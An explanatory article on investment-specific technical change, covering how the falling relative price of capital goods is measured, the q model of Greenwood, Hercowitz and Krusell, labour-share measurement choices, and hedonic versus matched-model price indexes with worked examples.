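# Investment-specific technical change and the falling relative price of capital

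## Capital, relative prices and the labour share

Investment-specific technical change is technical progress that lets an economy get more or better capital goods for the same sacrifice of consumption, without directly improving the production of anything else. Computing is the extreme example. When chip makers learn to pack more transistors onto a piece of silicon, a bakery that buys a computer gets more computing for its money, even though baking methods haven't changed. Economists look for this kind of progress in the price of capital goods relative to the price of what households consume. Some credit it with a large part of the growth in living standards, and some also blame it for part of the fall in workers' share of income. Others doubt both claims. The dispute depends on a few questions of national accounting and one theoretical question about pay.

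### Investment, the stock and its services

Capital in this literature means things, not money. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, defines a fixed asset in *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) as a produced asset that its owner uses in production, repeatedly or continuously, for more than a year. A bakery's oven is a fixed asset, but its flour is not, because the bakery uses it up, and land is not, because nobody produced it.

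BEA sorts fixed assets into structures, equipment and intellectual property products, which include software, research and development, and originals such as films. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. An elevator counts as part of a structure, and a new family home counts as investment, but the family's car counts as consumption. BEA added software to fixed assets in 1999, and research and film originals in 2013. Software is the intellectual property product that matters most for the price of machines, so "capital goods" here means structures, equipment and software.

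Investment is a flow, the spending on capital goods during a year. The capital stock is what firms own at a given moment, and capital services are the use they get from it over a year. A haulage company that buys ten lorries in a year may own sixty, and its capital services are a year's use of the whole fleet. If eight lorries' worth of the fleet wore out that year, gross investment was ten lorries and net investment was two.

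The writer Dror Poleg calculates from BEA data that intellectual property products made up 40.5 per cent of new US business investment in 2024 but only 15.1 per cent of the accumulated capital stock. Software goes out of date in a few years, while a warehouse from the 1970s may still be in use.

Nobody can count the services directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official productivity figures, assumes that they move in proportion to the stock, and it builds the stock up from past investment. As BLS's *Productivity Measures* explains, its statisticians take each year's spending on an asset, convert it into constant prices, and add up all past years, giving older purchases less weight. An asset of age $t$ with a service life of $T$ years gets the weight

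$$\frac{T-t}{T-\beta t},$$

where $\beta$ is 0.5 for equipment and 0.75 for structures. A machine with a ten-year life is therefore still doing 67 per cent of a new machine's work after five years, and a building halfway through its life is doing 80 per cent.

The machine's resale value drops faster than its usefulness because a buyer would get only its last five years, when it is least productive. On the same formula, ignoring interest, those years provide about a third of the work the machine does over its whole life. The machine therefore counts as one third of a new one in a stock that measures wealth, but as two thirds in the productive stock, which OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) describes as the surviving assets corrected for lost efficiency. The productive stock is the right one for questions about production.

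BLS combines assets such as lorries and warehouses by weighting each type by its rental price, the cost of using one unit for a year. A dollar's worth of computers gets more weight than a dollar's worth of warehouses because a computer's price has to be recovered over only a few years.

### From a price index to a relative price

Converting investment spending into constant prices can introduce large errors. A price index tracks the cost of a collection of goods, weighting each good by its share of spending, and is set to 100 in a chosen year. Statisticians call the index a deflator when they use it to convert spending into a quantity. Suppose firms' spending on machines rises from 100 to 110 million dollars while the price index for machines rises from 100 to 104. Real investment is then 110/1.04, or 105.8 million in the first year's prices, so firms bought 5.8 per cent more machinery. If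 the true price rise had been zero, they would have bought 10 per cent more. An error in the deflator carries over into measured investment and then into the measured capital stock, where it remains until the machines are retired.

The relative price of capital is the price index of investment goods divided by the price index of consumption goods. If machines cost 1 per cent more than a year ago and consumer goods cost 3 per cent more, the ratio falls by 1.9 per cent, from 1 to 1.01/1.03, or 0.981, even though the money price of machines has risen. Giving up the same basket of consumer goods now yields about 2 per cent more machines. If both rates persist for ten years, the relative price will fall by 18 per cent. General inflation raises both indices in the same proportion, so it does not change the ratio.

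Historical data show why "the price of capital" is an imprecise phrase. FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries BEA's price indexes back to 1929. The figures below come from FRED's *Real private fixed investment* for business structures, *Gross Private Domestic Investment* for business equipment and *Personal Consumption Expenditures* for consumer goods and services. The 2025 values in the equipment and consumer series date from an April 2026 update.

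| Price index, 2017 = 100 | 1929 | 2025 | Rise | Change relative to consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and services | 8.8 | 126.9 | 14-fold | – |
| Business structures | 3.2 | 135.9 | 42-fold | 2.9 times as high |
| Business equipment | 25.8 | 115.7 | 4.5-fold | 69 per cent lower |

Between 1929 and 2025, the price of buildings relative to consumption almost tripled, while the relative price of equipment fell by more than two thirds. The equipment figure depends heavily on how statisticians adjusted for improvements in machines. Recently, intellectual property prices have risen the least of the three. FRED's price index for all business investment was 116.0 in 2025, barely above the index for equipment alone even though the index for structures was 135.9, so intellectual property prices must have risen less than equipment prices.

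An average over all capital goods does not show this split, and it also depends on what it includes. In the economist Riccardo DiCecio's quarterly series, *Relative Price of Investment Goods*, the ratio was 0.876 at the end of 2024, with 2017 as 1. Dividing BEA's index for all business investment by its consumer index gives 0.92 for the same year. DiCecio finds that the relative price of equipment alone fell 27 per cent between 2012 and the end of 2023.

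### Why each input earns what it adds

Cheaper machines change incomes because firms respond to them, and the standard account of that response starts from a production function. This is a rule that gives the most output obtainable from given amounts of inputs:

$$Y = F(K, L),$$

with $Y$ for output, $K$ for capital services and $L$ for hours of labour. The marginal product of labour, written $F_L$, is the extra output from one more hour when capital stays the same. $F_K$ is the same thing for capital. Both normally shrink as a firm adds more of one input alone, since a tenth baker at a single oven has little to do.

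Now take a bakery company that sells at the going price, hires at the going wage $w$ and rents ovens at the going rate $R$. As long as another worker adds more to sales than the wage, hiring pays, and each hire lowers the marginal product a little. The company stops when the two are equal. The same reasoning applies to ovens. So under competition, with $p$ the price of output,

$$w = pF_L \quad\text{and}\quad R = pF_K.$$

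Suppose the company has 100 workers and 50 ovens and produces bread worth 3,000 dollars an hour after paying for flour and power. One more worker would add 18 dollars an hour and one more oven 24 dollars, so those are the wage and the rent. Workers receive 1,800 dollars and the owners of the ovens 1,200, which together make exactly 3,000. That is no accident of the numbers. Assume constant returns to scale, meaning that 1 per cent more of every input yields 1 per cent more output. One extra worker and half an extra oven then add 18 plus 12 dollars, and 30 dollars is 1 per cent of 3,000. In general,

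$$pY = wL + RK, \qquad \frac{wL}{pY} + \frac{RK}{pY} = 1.$$

The first fraction is the labour share, 60 per cent here, and the second is the capital share, 40 per cent. BLS assumes constant returns when it calculates productivity growth, according to its *Handbook of Methods*. Applied to a whole economy, $F$ is only an analogy, because no single firm makes everything, but most researchers who study capital prices accept it.

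Competition is the more fragile assumption. Let the bakery company have enough loyal customers to charge 10 per cent above cost. Its sales are now 3,300 dollars, while it still pays 1,800 in wages and 1,200 for ovens. Labour's share is 54.5 per cent, capital's is 36.4 per cent, and the remaining 9.1 per cent is pure profit, income that rewards neither work nor the use of any machine. With a markup $\mu$, the ratio of price to marginal cost, the labour share becomes

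$$\frac{wL}{pY} = \frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{wL}{wL+RK}.$$

Labour's share fell by more than five points in the example, although the ovens and their rent did not change. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, adds a second gap of this sort. An employer with power over wages can pay workers less than the value they add, which lowers labour's share without changing the payment for each machine.

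National accounts record wages, but they do not divide the remaining income between the return on capital and pure profit. Researchers have to estimate what using the capital should have cost and treat the excess as profit. One minus the labour share is therefore not the capital share in the theory, although newspapers often present it that way.

### Measuring the labour share

The labour share is the pay, including benefits, that workers receive for producing a given output, divided by the value of that output. BLS's *Estimating the U.S. labor share* gives the official US measure, which divides the compensation of employees plus an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their labour by gross value added (sales less purchased materials and services). Both amounts are in current dollars, so the calculation uses no deflator. An error in measuring computer prices therefore distorts the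 growth figures but does not affect the labour share.

One set of accounts can still give very different answers. The next figures are calculated from the US income table for 2019 that Karabarbounis reproduces.

| Way of counting | US labour share, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay over GDP | 53% |
| The same, leaving taxes on production (less subsidies) out of GDP | 57% |
| The same, splitting the income of the self-employed as the rest of the economy splits its income | 62% |
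| The same, also leaving out depreciation | 76% |

The first difficulty in measuring the labour share is that the income of the self-employed combines pay for work with income from capital. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose takings pay partly for driving and partly for the use of the car. BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees and counts the rest of their income as income from capital. It reports that for 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987 this imputed pay exceeded their entire income, which made their capital income negative. It also cites an estimate that the assumption accounts for about a third of the measured decline in the US share. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, published by the OECD, matched the self-employed to employees of the same sex, age group, education and industry, which raised the US share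 by 2.5 points. Karabarbounis prefers to give the self-employed the same labour share as everybody else, arguing that technology does not depend on whether a business is legally a company or a sole trader.

Depreciation makes the largest difference to the level of the labour share. Part of each year's output only replaces worn-out capital and can't be consumed, so DiSalvo and York prefer the net measure in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank on tax policy. By their figures, employees' pay in the second quarter of 2026 was 50.4 per cent of gross income and 68.3 per cent of income after depreciation and taxes. They stress that the second number is close to the 69 per cent of the late 1940s, but their series was at about 75 per cent in the 1970s, so it too shows a substantial fall since then.

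Karabarbounis includes depreciation in output when he measures the labour share, because replacing machines uses real resources and because statisticians estimate depreciation rather than observe it. As computers get cheaper and firms shift from buildings towards computers and software, which lose their value quickly, depreciation takes up a larger share of output and the gross labour share falls, even if owners are no richer. In *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that the gross and net labour shares fell together in most countries. They later named the United States as the most notable exception.

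The last choice is whose output to count. BLS covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of the economy. It leaves out government and non-profit bodies because statisticians measure their output largely by what they pay their staff, which pushes the labour share towards 100 per cent. Housing lowers the labour share, since nearly all the income from a house goes to its owner. *Trends in Factor Shares* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018) uses only corporations where possible. That removes housing, government and most of the self-employed, but it also leaves out 40 to 50 per cent of US GDP.

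The official US labour share was 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, but a different measurement convention changes that figure by ten points or more. The fall since the pandemic is better established. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) finds it across different measures and definitions.

The price index for equipment rose 4.2 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to FRED's quarterly series. *AI Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) connects rising producer prices for chips and computers with spending on AI. Over the longer record, however, equipment has become relatively cheaper, which raises the question of who gains if that trend continues. A cheaper oven can lead to cheaper bread, higher wages for bakers who now have more ovens to work with, fewer bakers, or a higher profit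 margin for the company.

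## Technical progress that is specific to capital goods

An oven can become cheaper relative to bread because oven makers have learned to build it with less labour and steel, which is technical progress. It can also become cheaper without technical progress, because demand for ovens has fallen, cheap imports have arrived, or wages have risen and baking takes more labour than building ovens. To infer technical progress from the relative price of capital, economists therefore need a model that links the two. Most start from the model that Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell presented in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), after a first version in 1992 called *Macroeconomic Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*.

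### The q model

The model has four equations:

$$y = zF(k_e, k_s, l), \qquad y = c + i_s + i_e,$$

$$k_e' = (1-\delta_e)k_e + q\,i_e, \qquad k_s' = (1-\delta_s)k_s + i_s.$$

Here $y$ is a year's output, $k_e$ the stock of equipment, $k_s$ the stock of structures and $l$ hours of work. The production function $F$ has constant returns to scale, and $z$ is the level of neutral technology. When $z$ rises by 1 per cent, the same equipment, structures and hours yield 1 per cent more output. People consume part of output, $c$, and invest the rest in structures, $i_s$, and equipment, $i_e$. A fraction $\delta_e$ of equipment and $\delta_s$ of structures wears out each year, and a prime marks next year's stock.

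The new element is $q$, the number of units of new equipment that one unit of output yields. A unit of equipment is a fixed amount of performance, so an oven that bakes twice as much as the old model counts as two units. Suppose output is 100, of which people consume 80 and put 8 into buildings and 12 into equipment. If $q$ is 1, they get 12 units of new equipment. If $q$ rises to 1.1, they get 13.2 units and still consume 80.

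Output $y$ stays at 100 in that year, because Greenwood and colleagues measure everything in units of consumption goods. BEA would record growth of 1.2 per cent, because it values the 13.2 new units at last year's prices. Oulton (2004), in *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, argues that BEA's practice is the right way to measure output. He accepts that consumption units suit a measure of welfare, but says that such a measure should also subtract depreciation.

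The price result follows from competition. A firm with one unit of output can sell it to households at the consumer price $p_c$ or turn it into $q$ units of equipment and sell each at $p_e$. If $q\,p_e$ were above $p_c$, every firm would make equipment and nobody would make bread. If it were below, nobody would make equipment. Both goods are on sale only when

$$q\,p_e = p_c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_e}{p_c} = \frac{1}{q}.$$

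When $q$ is 1.1, a unit of equipment costs 0.91 units of consumption. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) point out in *Accounting for Growth* that this is convenient because one needs only a price series for new equipment to calculate $q$.

Structures have no $q$ of their own, so their relative price is always one. This constant price does not match the long rise in the relative price of US buildings.

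The price also misses part of what $q$ covers in the equation for the equipment stock, because a company that buys a machine still has to finance it, install it and get it running. In *Investment Shocks and the Relative Price of Investment*, Justiniano, Primiceri and Tambalotti (2009) estimated a model of the business cycle with two separate disturbances. One affects how well the economy turns consumption into investment goods, and they measured it by the relative price. The other, which the relative price does not capture, affects how well the economy turns investment goods into capital ready for use. They found that this second disturbance was the most important driver of postwar US business cycles, and they think it probably reflects trouble in the financial sector.

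### Two industries that share a recipe

Nobody turns loaves into ovens, so the equation for $q$ looks like a trick. Oulton shows what lies behind it by starting from two industries, one making consumer goods and the other capital goods:

$$c = A_c F(k_c, l_c), \qquad x = A_i F(k_i, l_i).$$

Here $x$ is the output of capital goods, measured by performance, and $A_c$ and $A_i$ are the productivity levels of the two industries. The function $F$ is the same in both.

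Both industries pay the same wage $w$ and the same rent $R$. Since they share a production function, they also choose the same mix of labour and capital. Write $G(w,R)$ for the cost of the inputs that would make one unit of either good if productivity were 1. An industry with a productivity of 2 needs only half of those inputs. Competition drives each price down to cost, so

$$p_c = \frac{G(w,R)}{A_c}, \qquad p_i = \frac{G(w,R)}{A_i}, \qquad \frac{p_i}{p_c} = \frac{A_c}{A_i}.$$

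The input costs cancel, so wages, rents and general inflation drop out. Comparing this with the earlier result gives $q = A_i/A_c$. Total output in consumption units is $c + x/q$, which equals $A_cF(k_c,l_c) + A_cF(k_i,l_i)$. Because both industries have constant returns and use the same mix of capital and labor, this sum equals $A_cF(k,l)$ for the whole economy. So $z = A_c$, the productivity of the consumer-goods industry.

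If productivity grows by 4 per cent a year in capital goods and by 1 per cent in consumer goods, the relative price of capital falls by 2.9 per cent a year (1.01/1.04 = 0.971) and by 25 per cent over ten years. If input costs rise by 3 per cent a year, consumer prices rise by 2 per cent a year and the price of capital goods falls by 1 per cent.

So growth in $q$ measures the gap between the two industries' rates of progress. If productivity had grown by 4 per cent a year in both, the relative price would not have changed, and all of the progress would count as neutral in the model. If consumer-goods productivity stopped growing while capital-goods productivity continued to grow at 4 per cent, the relative price would fall by 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.9. Investment-specific progress would then be faster in the model, even though capital-goods productivity was growing no faster than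 before.

### Telling it apart from other kinds of progress

Output can rise through neutral progress, better use of machines that firms already own, or saving. Economists call progress that improves installed machines capital-augmenting. It changes the production function from $F(k,l)$ to $F(Bk,l)$, where a rise in $B$ makes every unit of capital do more work, whatever its age.

| What happens | Does output rise without new investment? | Relative price of new equipment |
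|---|---|---|
| Neutral progress ($z$ rises) | Yes | Unchanged |
| Investment-specific progress ($q$ rises) | No | Falls |
| Capital-augmenting progress ($B$ rises) | Yes | Unchanged |
| Capital accumulation ($i_e$ rises) | No | Unchanged |

Suppose a country has 100 units of equipment, 12 per cent of it wears out each year, and people invest 12 units of output a year to replace what wears out. If $B$ rises by 10 per cent, the equipment immediately does the work of 110 units. If $q$ rises by 10 per cent instead, the same investment produces 13.2 new units, which with the 88 remaining old ones makes 101.2 next year. The stock reaches 104.7 after five years and gradually approaches 110. If people stopped investing, they would gain nothing from the rise in $q$. Without any technical progress, they could also reach 101.2 next year by investing 13.2 units of output, but they would have to consume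 1.2 units less.

When $q$ rises by 10 per cent, the price of a new unit of equipment falls by 9 per cent, so the resale value of existing units falls by the same amount. A rise in $B$ does not reduce their resale value.

In practice neutral and capital-augmenting progress can be hard to separate. Greenwood and colleagues work with the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input has a fixed exponent:

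$$y = z\,k_e^{0.17}\,k_s^{0.13}\,l^{0.70}.$$

Under competition, the exponents are also the inputs' shares of income. With this function, a 10 per cent rise in the services of all equipment raises output by 1.6 per cent, as would a 1.6 per cent rise in $z$.

Three cases show how the definitions work.

If a new server chip does twice the work of its predecessor and costs the same to make, $q$ doubles for servers, and a firm benefits only when it buys a new server. If the same chip goes into a games console, households benefit directly and the productivity of consumer goods rises. Guerrieri, Henderson and Kim, in *Interpreting Investment-Specific Technology Shocks*, found that electric and electronic products made up 4 per cent of US consumption in 2004, so most but not all progress in electronics counts as investment-specific.

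A better way of organising a factory is neutral progress if every industry can use it. If only oven makers can use it, the progress is investment-specific, because ovens become cheaper relative to bread, even though they bake no better than before. If only bakeries can use it and it makes them 5 per cent more productive, $z$ rises by 5 per cent. Bread then becomes cheaper relative to ovens, so $q$ falls by 4.8 per cent even though oven makers are as productive as before.

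A software update that lets installed ovens bake faster can be either capital-augmenting or investment-specific progress, depending on how the vendor charges for it. A free update is capital-augmenting, since the owner invests nothing. BEA counts software as a capital good, so if the owner has to pay for the update, a cheaper or better one is investment-specific progress.

### Embodied progress and the argument over it

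The idea that technical progress is built into new machines is older than the q model. Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring progress, which most growth accounting still follows, applies $z$ to all capital alike. In a 1960 paper, quoted by Greenwood and Jovanovic, he objected that his own assumption treats technical progress as "something like time-and-motion study", when most innovations have to go into new equipment before they have any effect. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (2001), Solow gave the example of the jet engine, which could not raise productivity until airlines bought jet aircraft. Economists call such progress embodied, and progress that works without new equipment disembodied.

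In Solow's 1960 model all progress is embodied. Machines of different ages then have to be added up in units of performance, and the stock at the start of next year is

$$k_{t+1} = q_t i_t + (1-\delta)\,q_{t-1}i_{t-1} + (1-\delta)^2 q_{t-2}i_{t-2} + \dots$$

Old spending on machines adds less to the capital stock than the same spending today, because the machines have partly worn out and because a unit of output bought less performance (a lower $q$) at the time. If wear is 12 per cent a year and $q$ grows by 3 per cent a year, spending from ten years ago adds 21 per cent as much as spending today. With wear alone, it would add 28 per cent.

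If technical progress is built into new capital goods, investment both adds machines and brings the stock up to date. Fisher notes in *The new view of growth and business cycles* that a tax credit for equipment would then be worth more than the older theory implies. The economist Edward Denison calculated in 1964 that making the capital stock a year younger would hardly change output, and concluded that whether progress took this form mattered little for US policy. Greenwood and Jovanovic reply that he missed the point, because models with different sources of growth imply different policies.

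Solow admitted that embodiment was barely detectable in the data, and he offered two explanations. Embodiment works through the average age of equipment, which hardly changes when an economy grows steadily, so only large swings in investment would reveal it. Firms may also be able to add much new technology to old machines at low cost, and he had heard that chemical engineers design with this in mind.

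Jorgenson (1966), in *The Embodiment Hypothesis*, raised a deeper difficulty. Figures for spending, hours and output cannot separate embodied from disembodied progress, because a suitable choice of price index for capital goods turns one into the other. The Cobb-Douglas function above shows how. In the long run spending on equipment grows as fast as output, so the stock of equipment grows faster than output by the growth rate of $q$. Output per hour then grows at $(g_z + 0.17\,g_q)/0.70$, where $g_z$ and $g_q$ are the growth rates of $z$ and $q$. Here are three economies, with growth in per cent a year:

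| Growth of $z$ | Growth of $q$ | Growth of output per hour, in consumption units | Relative price of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 1.2 | Constant |
| 0.34 | 3 | 1.2 | Falls by about 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.2 | Falls by about 5 |

Consumption, hours and spending on equipment each grow at the same rate in all three rows. Progress is wholly disembodied in the top row and wholly embodied in the bottom row, and the rows can be distinguished only by the price of a constant amount of machine performance.

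Some of the later dispute was a misunderstanding. Greenwood and colleagues took Jorgenson to assume that $c + qi = zF(k,l)$, which makes one unit of consumption exchange permanently for one unit of machine performance and so rules out the falling price they wanted to explain. Oulton finds no such equation in Jorgenson's work, which starts from the accounting identity that the value of all output at current prices equals the value of all inputs. That identity allows any path for the relative price, and Oulton shows that the q model is a special case of Jorgenson's framework.

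Price data reopened the question of how much growth comes from technical progress embodied in capital. Hulten's *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* (1992) used price-based estimates of quality change and attributed as much as 20 per cent of productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1949 and 1983 to embodied progress. Greenwood and colleagues used a wider measure of growth and concluded that investment-specific change accounts for most of it.

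Quality-adjusted prices can't show whether machines are getting better or just cheaper to make. Solow imagines an economy where workers build machines by hand. Suppose a machine that used to take 100 hours now takes 80, or still takes 100 but does 25 per cent more work. Either way, the old amount of performance now takes 80 hours to produce, so the quality-adjusted price is the same in both cases. Solow remarks that anyone can tell a jet from a propeller aircraft by looking, but aggregates and price indexes will not show the difference. The phrase "investment-specific" covers both cases, and in both, society has to invest before it gains anything.

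### What the price result takes for granted

The step from a falling price to better technology needs five premises.

- Makers of capital goods and makers of consumer goods use labour and capital in the same proportions.
- Labour and capital move freely between the two industries, so that both pay the same wage and the same rent.
- Markups do not change in one industry relative to the other.
- The price index captures every improvement in quality.
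- Trade does not move the relative price for reasons unrelated to technology.

Solow worried that measurements of progress now depend on "complex hypotheses about pricing", and he urged researchers to try other hypotheses. The assumptions about proportions and mobility can be checked against data on the industries.

**Equal proportions.** They are not equal. Guerrieri and colleagues combined BEA's figures on capital stocks with a table that traces which industries make each kind of equipment. For 2004 they calculated these shares of each sector's income:

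| Sector | Labour | Equipment | Structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| Everything else | 72% | 15% | 13% |

Oulton explains that when wages rise relative to the rent on capital, as they do in a growing economy, costs rise more slowly in the industry that uses less labour. If that industry makes capital goods, they become relatively cheaper even when productivity grows at the same rate everywhere.

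The shares in the table give an idea of the size of the effect. Measure all prices relative to the output of the non-machinery sector. Let $\hat p$ be the growth rate of the price of machinery, $\hat w$ that of wages, and $a_M$ and $a_N$ productivity growth in the machinery and non-machinery sectors. In the long run the rent on equipment follows the price of equipment. The rent on structures stays constant, because the non-machinery sector builds them. Each price grows at the weighted average growth rate of input costs, less productivity growth:

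$$\hat p = 0.46\,\hat w + 0.43\,\hat p - a_M, \qquad 0 = 0.72\,\hat w + 0.15\,\hat p - a_N.$$

Solving the pair of equations gives $\hat p \approx 0.96\,a_N - 1.50\,a_M$. With 1 per cent productivity growth in both sectors, the relative price of machinery still falls by about 0.5 per cent a year. With 4 per cent growth in machinery and 1 per cent elsewhere, it falls by about 5 per cent a year, more than the 3-point gap in productivity growth. In both cases the price falls faster than the productivity gap because machinery makers are heavy users of machinery. A fall in its price lowers their costs by almost three times as much as costs elsewhere, and rising wages raise their costs less.

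The fall in the relative price of machinery can overstate how much faster productivity grows in machinery than in the rest of the economy. If the relative price falls by 3 per cent a year and productivity outside machinery grows by 1 per cent, machinery productivity must be growing by about 2.6 per cent. The gap between the sectors is then 1.6 points, little more than half the 3 points implied by the q model.

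Wholesale and retail services have the opposite effect. They account for 15 per cent of what buyers pay for equipment and software, but come from outside the machinery sector. Households also buy electronics, so the price of equipment relative to consumption falls only about four fifths as fast as the price of machinery relative to other output. Making both corrections brings the gap to about 2.3 points. These figures are rough because they use one year's shares and hold them fixed, but they suggest that the q model moderately overstates the productivity gap.

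When inputs cannot move quickly between industries, the relative price of capital can rise even if technology has not changed. A plant that makes cereal, for example, cannot start making lathes next month. Suppose orders for machinery jump and the industry must produce 10 per cent more with its existing plant. With a labour share of 46 per cent, it needs 23 per cent more hours, and the cost of the last machine rises by 12 per cent even if wages do not change. A boom can also hide technical progress. If productivity in machinery rises by 10 per cent while orders push output up by 20 per cent, the price stays about the same.

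In US data from the late 1950s to 1998, Fisher found that the relative price of business equipment tended to fall most when investment was growing fastest, whereas bottlenecks of this kind should make capital goods expensive in booms. He interpreted this as a sign that faster progress in making equipment sets off investment booms. Increasing returns could also explain the pattern, since equipment makers' unit costs might fall because they are selling more, but Fisher judged that the evidence favoured technology. Under either explanation, the pattern is evidence against the idea that immobile plant determined equipment prices in those decades.

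Immobile capital can still blur the timing of the link between technical progress and the relative price. Guerrieri and colleagues simulated an improvement in machinery productivity in a model where plant stays in its own sector, the two sectors have the different input shares shown above, and retailers add their services to equipment. The relative price did not mirror the improvement, whereas in the q model it does. They changed all three features at once, so their simulation does not show how much of the difference comes from immobile capital. Prices may also lag because firms are slow to change them. *Technology Shocks in a Two-Sector DSGE Model* (Basu, Fernald and Liu, 2014) assumes that changing the price of investment goods is costly, and finds that this helps to fit the relative price's response to new technology.

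Permanent changes in the price are easier to interpret than temporary ones. In *Interpreting shocks to the relative price of investment with a two-sector model*, Guerrieri, Henderson and Kim (2020) used a model that matches key features of US input-output data and cannot be reduced to a single sector. They concluded that the usual interpretation of shocks that permanently move the price of investment can still hold in such a model. Over a decade or more, firms can build new plant wherever it is profitable, so immobility matters much less, but the difference in input shares continues to affect the trend.

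## Measuring the price of a good that keeps improving

The q model requires the price of a constant amount of machine performance, but buyers pay for whole machines, whose performance changes. Nvidia's GB300, an AI chip released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It also does about 200 times as much work, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An index of sticker prices would show a more than fivefold rise over a period in which a given amount of computing became 97 per cent cheaper.

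Dividing price by speed corrects only crudely for quality. Buyers also care about memory and electricity use, and a chip twice as fast as another seldom costs twice as much, even when both are new. Statisticians mostly use matched-model indexes and hedonic regressions instead.

### Six chips, two methods

The table lists six invented chips, two released each year. Performance is in arbitrary units and prices are in dollars. The last two columns give each chip's price a year after release in two markets. In one, the maker cuts old prices by 5 per cent. In the other, competition forces the maker to cut them until they are in line with the new chips.

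| Chip | Released | Performance | Price at release | A year later, small cuts | A year later, full cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| B | Year 1 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| C | Year 2 | 225 | 1,200 | 1,140 | 900 |
| D | Year 2 | 900 | 2,400 | 2,280 | 1,800 |
| E | Year 3 | 400 | 1,200 | – | – |
| F | Year 3 | 1,600 | 2,400 | – | – |

A matched-model index compares each chip only with itself. For the change from year 1 to year 2, the statistician averages the price changes of chips A and B. For year 2 to year 3, she does the same with C and D, then multiplies the yearly changes together. The calculation doesn't use performance, because each chip is the same in both years. If the price cuts are small, averaging 5 percent a year, the index goes from 100 to 95 and then to 90.25.

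A hedonic regression compares different chips, using what the market charges for their characteristics. One simple version uses only release prices:

$$\ln p_i = \alpha + \delta_2 D_{2i} + \delta_3 D_{3i} + \beta \ln x_i + u_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the release price of chip $i$, $x_i$ is its performance, and $u_i$ is the part of the price that the equation does not explain. $D_{2i}$ equals 1 if the chip came out in year 2 and 0 otherwise, and $D_{3i}$ is defined the same way for year 3. Economists call these variables year dummies.

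Within each year, the chip with four times the performance costs twice as much. Since $4^{0.5} = 2$, $\beta$ is 0.5. A chip with C's performance would have cost $1{,}000 \times 2.25^{0.5}$, or 1,500 dollars, in year 1, had one existed. C costs 1,200, which is 20 per cent less, so $e^{\delta_2} = 0.8$. E performs exactly as well as B and costs 1,200 instead of 2,000, so $e^{\delta_3} = 0.6$. The hedonic index is 100, 80 and 60. These prices fit the equation perfectly, but real prices scatter around it, so the estimated year effects have a margin of error.

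With small cuts, the price of computing falls by 10 per cent on the matched-model index and by 40 per cent on the hedonic index. If firms spend the same amount on chips in year 3 as in year 1, they buy 11 per cent more computing by the first index and 67 per cent more by the second. With full cuts, A and B lose 20 per cent of their price in the first year, and C and D lose 25 per cent in the second. The matched-model index is then 100, 80 and 60, the same as the hedonic index.

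Matched-model and hedonic indexes disagree when improvements reach buyers through new chips and the old chips keep their prices, because a matched-model index never compares the new chips with the old ones. Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms (2003), in *When Do Matched-Model and Hedonic Techniques Yield Similar Measures?*, showed that certain matched-model indexes come close to hedonic ones when there are frequent prices for models that do not change.

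When price cuts are small, the hedonic index isn't necessarily the right one. A buyer whose system accepts only chip B still pays 1,900 dollars in year 2 and doesn't benefit from the better deal on C. An index built on new releases describes the best available deal and can overstate the fall in what people pay. The hedonic index is also inaccurate if its regression leaves out a characteristic that buyers pay for.

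Measuring price per unit of performance gives yet another result. For the two new chips together, it fell 70 per cent, from 6 dollars in year 1 to 1.80 in year 3. Part of the fall comes from the move to bigger chips, which already gave more performance per dollar in year 1.

### From mail-order catalogues to microprocessors

Gordon (1990), in *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices*, applied both methods to American equipment from 1947 to 1983. He based his indexes on 25,650 prices, almost all from sources the official statistics did not use: Sears catalogues, *Consumer Reports*, and records of what airlines paid for aircraft and what power companies paid for generators. For goods with many models on sale each year, such as computers and tractors, he ran hedonic regressions. For most of the catalogue goods, he compared only models that were identical in both years. He accepted only transaction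 prices or close substitutes, because a list price can stay the same while the discount changes.

Gordon counted two machines as equal if they would earn their owner the same revenue after operating costs. An airliner that burns less fuel therefore counts as better, even if it flies no faster. He checked this against the second-hand market, where the relative prices of aircraft models closely followed his estimates of what they could earn.

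Robert Gordon's equipment price index rose 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly than the official one, which over 36 years makes a nearly threefold difference in the price level. By his index, real investment in equipment grew by 6.1 per cent a year instead of 3.2, and the relative price of equipment, roughly constant in the official figures, fell substantially. Greenwood and colleagues based their estimates on his index.

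Nobody repeated Gordon's work for later years, so economists extended his series statistically. Cummins and Violante (2002), in *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)*, took the years for which both indexes existed and estimated how Gordon's index for each type of equipment depended on the official index, a time trend and GDP growth. They then applied those equations to the official figures for 1984 to 2000. For computers and software they kept the official indexes, which they considered better than the equations' estimates. Using the resulting series for 24 types of equipment and software, they estimated that investment-specific technology grew by 4 per cent a year over the whole period and by more than 6 per cent a year in the 1990s.

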